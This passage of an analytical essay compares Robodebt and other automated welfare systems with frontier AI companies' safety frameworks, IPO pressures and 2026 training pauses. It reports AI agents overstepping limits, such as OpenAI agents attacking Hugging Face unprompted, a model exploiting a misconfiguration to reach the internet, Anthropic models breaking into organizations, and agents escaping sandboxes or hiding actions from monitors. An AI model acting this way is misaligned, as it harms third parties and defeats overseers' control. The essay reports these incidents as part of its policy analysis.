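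Ruston and a member of the government's own aged care advisory panel have both compared the tool to Robodebt. The comparison is fair on the locked-in result but weaker legally, because Robodebt was unlawful. It is also weaker on evidence of harm, because payslips could show whether a Robodebt debt was false, while clinicians can disagree about how much care a person needs.

### Who admits to automating

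The public can only challenge an automated decision if it knows that the decision was automated. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner examined the websites of 23 federal agencies that the law authorizes to use automated decision-making. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports the results:

- Four agencies disclosed that they used it: the tax office, Services Australia, the Department of Veterans' Affairs and the health department.
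- Nine mentioned it without confirming whether they used it.
- Ten did not mention it at all.

Outside evidence suggested that two of the last 19 agencies did use automation. The reviewers could not tell whether the other 17, or 74 percent of those reviewed, used it. Some of them may not automate anything, since permission to use a computer does not prove that an agency uses one. The review therefore does not show that 19 agencies were hiding something, only that an outsider could not tell which ones used automation. One regulator had published a statement that it did not use AI without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement may have been accurate, since a fee calculator is not AI, but it could easily have misled readers about whether the regulator used automation.

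Disclosing that a computer makes decisions is a much lower standard than explaining how it makes them. The health department was one of the four agencies that disclosed their use of automated decisions, but a year later the Ombudsman found the department's explanation of its aged-care algorithms inadequate.

The Royal Commission had recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The Attorney-General's Department is leading that work, and iTnews reported in July 2026 that the government was moving to regulate automated decision-making. The framework had been in preparation since 2023, but agencies did not wait for it, and the aged-care tool started in the meantime.

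The National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for disabled people, is also moving toward automated decisions. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes plans for computer-guided tools that would generate a person's budget after an assessment of their needs. The government has also put forward a bill that would allow automated decisions in the scheme. Legislating first is an improvement on Robodebt, whose designers avoided asking parliament. But Robodebt and the employment penalties were both put on hold because they broke the law, and that protection disappears once a statute permits a computer to decide, even if its decisions are bad.

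### Where savings pressure is documented

None of the evidence on the Targeted Compliance Framework includes a savings target. The Ombudsman found that the process was rushed, with DEWR consulting Services Australia on a large bill within about a month, and blamed unchecked assumptions. Savings are also an unlikely motive for the delay in stopping the cancellations, because at the average repayment all 985 would have saved about A$1.4 million, far less than the repairs cost. This reasoning does not apply to the reconnection rule, where tens of thousands of cancellations a year could save a substantial amount. Political pressure to be seen enforcing job-search rules is a more plausible influence in both cases, but this is an inference.

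In aged care the evidence is a little stronger. The department has said that funding is limited and that standard assessments let it distribute the money consistently. Fixed rules also make spending easier to predict, and overrides would probably raise it. A finance official would therefore have good reason to want overrides removed, but no published document shows that anyone removed them for that reason. About 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, which may have made the department reluctant to delay the launch.

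In January 2026 Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people, began a six-state pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Technology companies use AI to review requests for certain treatments, including some nerve stimulators and skin substitutes. The companies have an explicit financial incentive because they receive a share of the spending that their reviews avert. Medicare plans to run the pilot until the end of 2031.

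Suppose a company keeps 15 percent of what it saves and reviews 100 requests for a US$10,000 procedure, of which 20 are unnecessary. It earns US$30,000 by refusing only those 20. Refusing 10 necessary procedures as well would earn it another US$15,000, or US$7,500 if doctors get half of those refusals reversed. Medicare's rules reduce the incentive to refuse necessary care, because a clinician has to make each refusal, doctors can resubmit requests, and the company's pay also depends on quality measures. How well these rules work depends on whether Medicare finds the wrong refusals that no doctor contests. This payment rule, like the Dutch requirement that extra enforcement pay for itself, puts pressure on whoever handles the individual case.

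The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to pick out possibly fraudulent requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for staff to review. The National Audit Office reported in 2023 that the department planned to invest about £70 million in such analytics over three years and expected to save about £1.6 billion by 2030–31. How these savings forecasts affect individual decisions is not public. An internal assessment, which the legal charity Public Law Project obtained in 2024, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model selected.

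The department's defence is that a person always makes the final decision. That is a real difference from MiDAS, but people also made the reasonable-excuse decisions in Australia. The Guardian reported in 2024 that about two-thirds of the housing benefit claims flagged as high-risk by another of the department's automated systems were legitimate. A review that finds something wrong in one case out of three may be worth doing if honest claimants only have to take a phone call, but much less so if their payments stop while they wait. In December 2025 a new law gave the department the power to have banks check accounts for signs that a claimant is not eligible. The government has said that the law will save £1.5 billion over five years, so officials again have a figure to meet before they know what the checks can find.

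## AI companies under competitive pressure

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, can lose customers to a rival within months, a risk none of the welfare agencies faced. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell similar products to many of the same buyers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have also competed for investors. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a safety framework, a published policy on which tests and protections a model needs before the company trains it further or releases it. They have both rewritten these policies with their rivals in mind.

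### Revenue, share sales and release dates

The pressure is easiest to document at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, because it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to disclose its finances. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives its revenue as US$16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from US$11.56 billion in the second. That 47 percent growth disappointed investors because revenue had grown by 145 percent the quarter before. By October they valued the company at roughly US$1.5 trillion, down from US$2 trillion in mid-August, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

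In June, Anthropic filed confidential papers for a listing, which Fortune (2026) read as a sign that it meant to go public before OpenAI. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised US$81.3 billion, beating the US$75 billion record that SpaceX had set in June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called going public this year "ill-advised", and the company plans to wait until 2027 to see how the market receives others.

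By 30 September, Anthropic had also committed to spend about US$895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. Like a booked saving, the commitment makes sense only if a forecast comes true.

The forecast depends on new models. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old, and prices for older capabilities fall quickly. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20 percent in September. That month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on the 1st and Claude Opus 5.5 on the 22nd, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on the 30th, according to 9to5Mac, Reuters, AFP and 9to5Google.

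A one-month pause would cost Anthropic about US$3 billion in revenue in the next quarter, assuming that its revenue would otherwise grow by another 47 percent, to about US$24.9 billion, and that the pause would delay the whole growth curve by a month. Growth of 47 percent a quarter is about 13.6 percent a month, so the delay would reduce the quarter's revenue by 12 percent. Anthropic could afford this loss, since it had US$131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, as the AI blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

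The company could less easily afford to fall behind permanently. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, its cloud computing agreements total around US$450 billion over seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of them. That is US$45 billion to US$64 billion a year, against revenue of about US$68 billion a year at the third-quarter pace. The pressure therefore comes more from the fear that customers who leave won't return than from the sales lost during a short pause.

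Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own filing, and companies that sell shares have a legal reason to list everything that might go wrong. Anthropic's list took up 93 of 335 pages, but the finance professor Jay Ritter said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. Outside shareholders have less power over Anthropic than over most listed companies, because a single special share gives its seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). But the founders also lose money when the share price falls, since they own about 10 percent of the company, worth nearly US$150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

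### OpenAI's clause about riskier rivals

OpenAI first published its safety framework in 2023 and issued a second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April 2025. The new version lets the company "adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company attached four conditions. Before using the clause it would:

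- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had really changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. Some safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing a model, for example to build a weapon. If a rival's model will help anyone who asks, a would-be attacker OpenAI turns away can use that model instead. These safeguards then protect almost nobody, while OpenAI's honest customers still face refusals and delays.

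The clause drew immediate criticism. Fortune (2025) contacted critics including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the change came shortly after reports that OpenAI had sharply shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4, so it looked like part of a trend.

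The conditions are stricter than critics' worry about a race to the bottom might suggest. The fourth should stop OpenAI from sinking to its rival's level, but it does not prevent a chain in which one company relaxes its safeguards because of a reckless rival, a second relaxes its own because of the first, and each remains slightly more careful than the company it cites. The public acknowledgement is probably the most useful of the four, because outsiders can check whether it happened. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the other three, just after a competitor has released something OpenAI's customers may want.

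### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original promise was firmer. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. This was a stop rule, a condition written in advance under which an organization pauses a system or switches it off. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's statement that its system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety work falls behind.

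Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. Anthropic argued that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks it had hoped for. It wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member described the old rule as "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

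The board member's comparison to Odysseus defends the old policy better than the new one. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he expected to want to steer toward the rocks later, and a promise that binds a company only while it is easy to keep does little good. But Anthropic wrote the 2023 pledge when it had much less to lose and could still hope that rivals would copy it. Some did publish frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU drew on them, but nobody made the other companies stop.

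Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pledge with a safety roadmap, published risk reports with outside review, and an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Yeni Safak, none of the three big sellers has kept the lead for long. In such a market, a company that pauses only when it has a significant lead will seldom have to pause.

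The policy has also become harder to follow. Anthropic published four versions in the 29 months before February 2026. It then issued version 3.0 and, by 8 July, four more, according to the latest version's changelog. The later changes were probably small, judging by the version numbers, but anyone checking what the company has promised now has to work out which version applies.

### When a lone pause backfires

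Whether Anthropic's argument holds depends on how much safer the company is than its rivals and how many customers it would lose by pausing.

Consider a hypothetical market split evenly between two companies. The careful one would cause 10 serious accidents a year if it served everybody, and its careless rival would cause 30. If neither pauses, the expected total is 20 a year, half of 10 plus half of 30. Pausing would let the careful company halve its full-market rate to 5, but some of its customers would leave for the rival.

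| What the careful company does | Its market share afterwards | Expected accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on | 50% | 20 |
| Pauses and loses few customers | 45% | 18.75 |
| Pauses and loses many customers | 30% | 22.5 |

The break-even point is a market share of 40 percent, so a pause by one company alone makes the world safer unless it drives away more than a fifth of that company's customers. If the two companies start out equally careful, the pause always helps, because customers who leave are no worse off than before. Anthropic's argument holds only if its rivals are considerably more dangerous than it is, and every developer has a motive to believe this about its rivals.

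With the same numbers, OpenAI's third condition looks hard to meet. If the careful company relaxed its safeguards and its accident rate rose from 10 to 20, still better than the rival's 30, the total would rise from 20 to 25. To bring it back to 20, the company would have to win over all of the rival's customers. An honest assessment would seldom allow the adjustment for accidents of this kind, but it could for deliberate misuse, because attackers pick whichever model is least protected.

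This sketch leaves out what the paused company does during the pause and whether its example influences others. It also treats the loss of customers as a guess. Some evidence on that came in the summer and autumn of 2026, when both companies stopped some of their work.

### The pauses of 2026

The immediate cause was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without being told to. Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. Anadolu Agency reported that month that Anthropic's models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests.

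| Period in 2026 | What the company stopped | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: training of models for release, and its largest planned training run | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second |
| August | Anthropic: cybersecurity tests with outsiders, and its riskier training environments | Its own models' break-ins | Several weeks |
| From 20 September | OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model got onto the internet | 11 days |
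| October | OpenAI: planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests | Release shelved |
| Disclosed in October | Anthropic: start of training for a new base model | Weak protection against theft of the model | More than a month |

The companies made all of these decisions themselves. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), TIME's article on the August pause, reports that OpenAI was also moving resources toward safety. The dates for that pause come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, and those for Anthropic's pause come from its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. On 28 September, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

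Accounts differ on what caused the September pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes it to a research model that exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Associated Press attributed it to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. Both may have influenced the company, which disclosed the probing only hours before news of the pause.

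OpenAI spent the 11-day pause attacking its own defenses with teams of AI agents, which tried to break out of their restricted environments. They found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its services. Some of these would have let agents escape, move between systems and reach the internet. In a statement reproduced by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no easy way for agents to escape while hiding from its monitors. That is its own assessment, but the flaws support the decision to pause, since they would have existed even if no one had looked for them. OpenAI fixed them, cut off internet access and restarted training on 1 October.

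The effect of these pauses is better measured in time than in money, because the companies continued to sell their existing models. Yeni Safak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail the leading paid ones by only about four months. If OpenAI's 11-day pause had halted all its progress, it would have used up about 9 percent of that lead. On the same assumption, Anthropic's delay of more than a month, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) takes from the prospectus, would have used up at least a quarter. These are upper limits for delays of these lengths, since companies can continue research, data design and customer service while a training run waits.

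Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the quarter that included its August pause, but thezvi blames less popular models, a strong rival in GPT-6 Astra, customers' concerns about data retention and perhaps seasonal habits, and does not mention the pause. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, within a week of restarting its largest run. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the most expensive of the five decisions, because it held back a finished product with a launch date. Even so, thezvi was already expecting a version 6.2 by the time Anthropic filed its prospectus.

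This suggests that stopping for days or weeks does a leading developer little harm, which weakens the claim that no company can risk stopping alone. It doesn't show that a six-month pause would do little harm. Anthropic halted risky work in August, half a year after giving up its promise to do so. OpenAI, too, paused because of an incident that had already happened. The pauses count as robust safeguards, but they came only after something had gone wrong in a way that outsiders noticed.

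### Disclosure and dissent

Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. A company that doesn't know what its systems are doing can't warn the victims, so the first delay need not have involved concealment.

Later disclosures are harder to excuse in that way. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, when it also explained what its tests had found. Some delay in publishing the findings was reasonable, because disclosing a software flaw before others have repaired it helps attackers. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web relies on, and its maintainers needed to issue a corrected version. But announcing the restart would not have helped attackers, and for three weeks the public had no way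 to know that the pause was over.

The day before OpenAI's announcement, the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this. The company has also been reviewing its models' activity since July and has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized actions by its agents. The notorious attack was therefore one of many incidents, most of which the public had not heard about.

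The best-known dissenter of the autumn was Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity in the company had vested. With a stock market listing two months away, he may have given up a large sum, which makes his sincerity easier to believe but is not evidence that he is right. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto's essay on the politics of the affair, describes his resignation as one of the events that brought safety worries into the mainstream.

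Coxon was one of around 5,300 employees. The equity that made it costly for him to leave also gave colleagues with milder doubts a reason to stay quiet until they could sell their shares. Protest resignations are therefore as poor a measure of how many employees are worried as appeals were of how many benefit debts were wrong.

### The argument over slowing down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own warning, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. First, AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved swarm of agents might do with greater abilities. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over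 the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it, not that they should halt training. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He considered today's models worth studying and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's 11 days offer modest support for that view, since its researchers clearly found work to do in that time.

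He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Only the second and third steps would slow companies down. Evaluators can confirm that a company is keeping a promise to go slower, but the first step does not include such a promise. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination in the second step would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, even for a good reason.

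Altman agreed that frontier development needs pacing and said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither reply endorsed the full plan, and that Anthropic and xAI were urging caution while raising money to build faster.

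Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Without support from either government, there is no one to carry out the third step, and the second may be illegal without Washington's support.

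The political scientist Dave Karpf has made the most developed case against Amodei himself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere and agrees that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but writes that he "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and that all the proposals would benefit it. He expects the company to revise them whenever they get in its way, and he doubts that evaluators without legal authority can hold it to anything.

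Karpf is right about the listing, but it proves less than he implies. A company can sell shares and still train its models slowly, and Anthropic's founders kept control of the votes. His prediction that proposals would change when they became inconvenient has better support, because Anthropic had already dropped one such commitment in February. Ten days after calling for a slower pace, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The release was compatible with the essay, which did not oppose new releases, but it shows how little the first step alone restricted the company.

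The prospectus is harder to reconcile with the essay. Amodei had written that the use of AI to improve AI must be "pursued very carefully, if at all". In thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic has made this use of AI the core of its business plan and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that the company will admit evaluators but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic did tell investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less constrained competitors, and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them properly. Investors bought the shares at US$83, above the initially proposed range of US$70 to US$78.

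On the day trading began, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment to be confident that its systems were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Taken literally, this commits Anthropic to slow down even if its competitors did not, which the company had declined to promise in February. But the promise sets no threshold or date, and Anthropic decides when it is confident enough. The 2023 pledge listed the protections a model needed at each level, so an outsider could at least have tried to show that the company had broken it.

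## Where the comparison with more capable AI holds and where it fails

Writers on AI often cite Robodebt as a preview of what is coming. Moynihan warns governments against using citizens as "lab rats" for unproven AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes legal controls for AI agents and cites Robodebt as a documented case of automated decisions causing harm at scale without adequate legal control. Both warnings rest on an analogy between an averaging formula and systems that work very differently, so the lesson carries over only under certain conditions.

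### The argument as premises

1. An organization counts the benefits of a system before it knows whether the system works.
2. The harm falls mainly on people who have little power to object.
3. Doubts reach the people in charge through staff who answer for delivering the system.
4. The organization therefore keeps using the system after evidence of harm has appeared.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because someone outside the project may notice the harm and force a stop, as the courts eventually did with Robodebt. It follows only if we also assume that no outsider can do this in time.

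| Premise | Public agencies | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits counted early | Documented for Robodebt, the Dutch tax authority and UK fraud analytics, but not for the Targeted Compliance Framework | Documented for Anthropic, which has committed to computing costs that only future revenue can cover |
| Harm falls on people with little voice | Largely true | False for big customers, true for many people who never chose the product |
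| Doubts pass through those who deliver | True of Robodebt; elsewhere, misunderstanding between teams mattered more | Partly true, since outside testers now have some access |
| No outsider can force a stop in time | True of Robodebt for years | No outsider ordered the 2026 pauses, but public incidents prompted several of them |

Public agencies meet the premises better than companies do, partly for structural reasons. Carney summarizes an analysis by Jacob Priergaard, who argues that the department delivering Australian welfare could not change policy, because another department set it. When the budget required savings, the delivery department could mainly offer cheaper service or tougher compliance, and with automation it could promise both. Priergaard thinks the reforms that followed the Royal Commission did not change this arrangement, so the next round of savings could lead to a similar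 proposal.

The people affected also still have little room to object. *Australian Social Services Scandals*, a published lecture (Carney, 2026), reports Deloitte's finding that 194,670 of the 641,135 people subject to job-search rules had a payment suspended in a single quarter. Most got the money back later, but someone on a payment below the poverty line can miss the rent in the meantime.

### Robodebt was not AI

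The Australian social policy scholar Paul Henman makes this objection in the title of a 2025 article, which says that Robodebt "was not a techno-failure". According to Carney, Henman blames a culture in which public servants, whom he calls "useful idiots", were too eager to please ministers. Zajko (2026), who draws on Dutch examples, similarly argues that people often wrongly blame AI for problems in public administration, and expects the problems of welfare surveillance to be familiar from history. Graycar and Masters (2021), in *A failure of artificial intelligence*, go further and call the process malign, meant directly or collaterally to harm and stigmatize recipients. The inquiries documented a wish for savings and some deliberate deception of other officials, but neither requires a wish to hurt anyone, so Henman's account is better supported.

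Henman seems largely right about the cause, but that doesn't invalidate the comparison with more capable AI. Better software would be enough if bad arithmetic had been the whole problem, but an office culture that punishes bad news would persist even with a better model. However, that culture would also persist if the office switched to paper forms, in which case Robodebt would have no particular lesson for AI.

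Two facts suggest that the computer mattered too. It let the department send about as many letters in a week as officers had checked files in a year, which the same staff could not have done without it, whatever the department's culture. And in Michigan, reviewers reversed fraud findings that the computer had made alone at nearly twice the rate of those it had passed to an investigator. Both kinds of finding came from the same agency, under the same law and in the same period. The investigators may have received easier cases, and their record was still dreadful, but removing people probably made a bad process worse.

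The objection also matters less for public agencies than it sounds, because much of what they are installing now isn't AI in the modern sense either. The aged care assessment tool follows fixed rules. Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* argues, in terms Henman might accept, that every welfare program has to balance its budget against care for people with complex needs, and that officials try to escape this tension by giving part of the decision to a computer.

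### Companies have customers and rivals

A company that sells a bad product can lose its customers, but a Newstart recipient could not take her claim to another department. Companies also abandon faulty systems without a public inquiry. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars, based on ten years of the company's hiring decisions. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) recounts that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges, and that Amazon dropped the project after concluding it could not reliably correct the bias. A reduced version apparently stayed in limited use into 2018.

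Amazon had good reason to stop using the tool, since it would have missed out on good employees. The rejected applicants had no power to make it stop, because they weren't customers and couldn't know how the tool had scored them. Market pressure works well against harms that buyers can see and suffer from themselves, but much less well against harms to other people.

Those other people sometimes have a powerful ally, such as a state government. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over incidents that included the Hugging Face attack. As Blycha and colleagues summarize the case, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The court has not yet ruled on these claims. Hugging Face also knew that someone had attacked it, whereas people with a bad risk score often don't know they have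 one.

Customer choice may even make things worse when the customer is a government agency. Suppose two companies offer debt-detection systems. One finds A$50 million in debts, of which 5 percent are false, so A$47.5 million is real. The other finds A$80 million, of which half is false, so A$40 million is real. An agency that has already booked A$80 million and judges success by debts raised will buy the worse system. The sellers compete, but the claimants have no say in which system the agency buys.

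### The sample contains only scandals

The most damaging objection to any claim about how often pressure leads to harm is that pressure may be just as common in projects that don't fail. Suppose 800 of 1,000 automated welfare projects face a savings target, and 1 percent of projects fail badly with or without one. There will be ten scandals, eight of them in projects with a target. Anyone who picks three of the ten at random has roughly an even chance of finding savings pressure in all three, even though it had no effect.

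A fair sample would include projects that officials dropped. Australia's disability insurance agency built a chatbot called Nadia to take over parts of case management and respond to people's emotions. According to *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), it never got past a pilot, because one wrong decision might disrupt a person's ability to live a normal life. In July 2021 the agency also shelved a plan to score applicants and assign each one of 400 template budgets. There was some pressure to save money, since the agency had hoped the plan would cut staffing costs and processing time. Georgia van Toorn's *Did we learn nothing from robodebt?* says the Morrison government's reforms were ultimately judged too risky and politically untenable. The government is now planning something similar, so officials may have postponed this plan rather than dropped it.

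Some harm also occurred without any apparent pressure. From 2004 to 2020, Centrelink misallocated people's earnings whenever a pay fortnight overlapped two benefit periods. Nobody intended or noticed the error, which produced at least 100,000 wrong payments, some of them too low. After a tribunal ruled on the issue in 2024, the department fairly promptly suspended recovery of the affected debts. Britain's Universal Credit had a comparable problem with the timing of wages. Carney reports that the British government refused to change the scheme after adverse findings because rebuilding it would have cost too much.

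Organizations make mistakes without pressure. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that pressure matters more once somebody has found the mistake, because it determines how much the organization loses by fixing it. Applying the lesson to more capable AI requires only this weaker claim, which Robodebt's internal documents support directly. We don't know how many projects under pressure end like Robodebt.

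### Better systems may make fewer mistakes

More capable AI may reduce errors in welfare administration, as earlier automation did. *The Automated Welfare State* credits Centrelink's older computer systems with preventing some of the worst errors while the agency was losing experienced staff. Tools that predict long-term unemployment also sort people much more accurately than chance.

A more accurate system can still make more mistakes if it handles more cases. If officers check 20,000 files a year and get 10 percent wrong, they make 2,000 mistakes. A system that gets only 2 percent wrong but handles 20,000 files a week makes 20,800 a year. Its error rate would have to fall below about 0.19 percent for it to make fewer mistakes than the officers. This is an argument against automated enforcement campaigns, where the agency chooses how many people to pursue. It doesn't apply to decisions that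 someone has to make anyway, such as whether to pay a new claim, where a lower error rate is an improvement.

It also matters who the errors affect. A Flemish model for predicting long-term unemployment was 2.6 times more likely to wrongly classify jobseekers as high-risk if they were born abroad. A mistaken label may help someone if it brings extra training, but it penalizes people for being immigrants if it brings compulsory programs and the threat of losing benefits.

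The strongest objection is that a capable AI system could have done the check that Robodebt left out, by contacting employers, reading payslips and matching them to fortnights at almost no cost per case. There is no obvious technical reason why a modern system couldn't do much of this. But the check would have reduced the A$6,793.80 debt in the earlier example to nothing, and repeating it over hundreds of thousands of files would have wiped out the forecast savings. In 2015 officials chose the method that let them keep the forecast. Cheap checking is progress because it removes the excuse that careful work costs too much, but it doesn't give officials a reason to want results that undercut their forecast.

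A vendor's claim of accuracy would also need the random check that Robodebt's department skipped.

### What capability changes

*The Automated Welfare State* uses Henman's scale, which rates AI as least risky when it recognizes patterns, riskier when it sorts people into categories and riskiest when it makes predictions about them. More capable systems differ from Robodebt in at least four ways, though the evidence is stronger for some of these differences than for others.

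A learned model's errors are harder to isolate than those of a fixed rule. Averaging fails in the same way for everyone whose income varies, while a model may fail for a particular combination of traits that nobody has listed. The evidence for this is good, as the Flemish case illustrates. But people often confuse complexity with secrecy. Hogan-Doran's *Computer says no* notes that the person affected by an algorithmic decision can rarely see its full basis, partly because agencies may keep the algorithm, its inputs or the way they use it secret. Robodebt used primary-school arithmetic, yet the experienced barrister and legal aid solicitors who challenged it in court could not find out exactly how it worked.

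Automation also removes staff who might object, and this removal is well documented. Most Australian jobseekers now qualify for an online-only service with no case manager. In Ontario, welfare software took over deciding claims from caseworkers, who devised elaborate workarounds to recover some of their discretion, so staff who remain can soften a bad system. Nobody has measured how many objections an agency loses without such staff. Robodebt's remaining officers did object, to little effect. Frimpong argues that staff also lose skill and confidence, so an agency can't simply return to human judgment after it withdraws a system. That seems plausible, and older research on automation supports it, but he offers no measurements from welfare offices.

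Fluent explanations might make wrong decisions look reasoned, but this is still conjecture with only indirect support. In *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme*, Lazarus and Townsend say they think officials trusted Robodebt partly because its output expressed no doubt. They also cite research showing that people more readily accept a decision as fair when they can follow the reasoning behind it. A language model could write a clear, polite letter for every debt, including the false ones, and recipients might then contest fewer debts. Explanations could also lead people to contest more of them. Robodebt's notices explained nothing, and a letter that accurately set out the averaging would have helped thousands of people spot the error. The effect depends on whether the explanation describes how the system reached its result or merely sounds as if it does. Researchers could test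 this fairly easily by sending people different letters.

Finally, systems that can act spread errors faster. Robodebt is evidence of that speed, and in Michigan, wrong findings led straight to automatic deductions from people's pay. Blycha and colleagues point to published incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions. No welfare agency discussed here let such an agent identify debts, rule on them and collect them by itself, so the danger in that setting is a fairly small extrapolation from two separate bodies of evidence.

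### One benefit decision, made two ways

The woman who lost her job halfway through the year truthfully reported no income while on Newstart, but averaging gives her a debt of A$6,793.80. Suppose the department had instead trained a model on its old compliance files. From her yearly pay, number of employers, age, postcode and past dealings with Centrelink, the model estimates an 84 percent chance that she under-reported and predicts an overpayment of A$2,900, although she still owes nothing.

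#### The claimant

Payslips showing when she worked would refute either figure, so she could contest a learned model's estimate with the same evidence. She might be less inclined to look for the payslips, though, since A$2,900 is a more believable debt than one for nearly everything she received.

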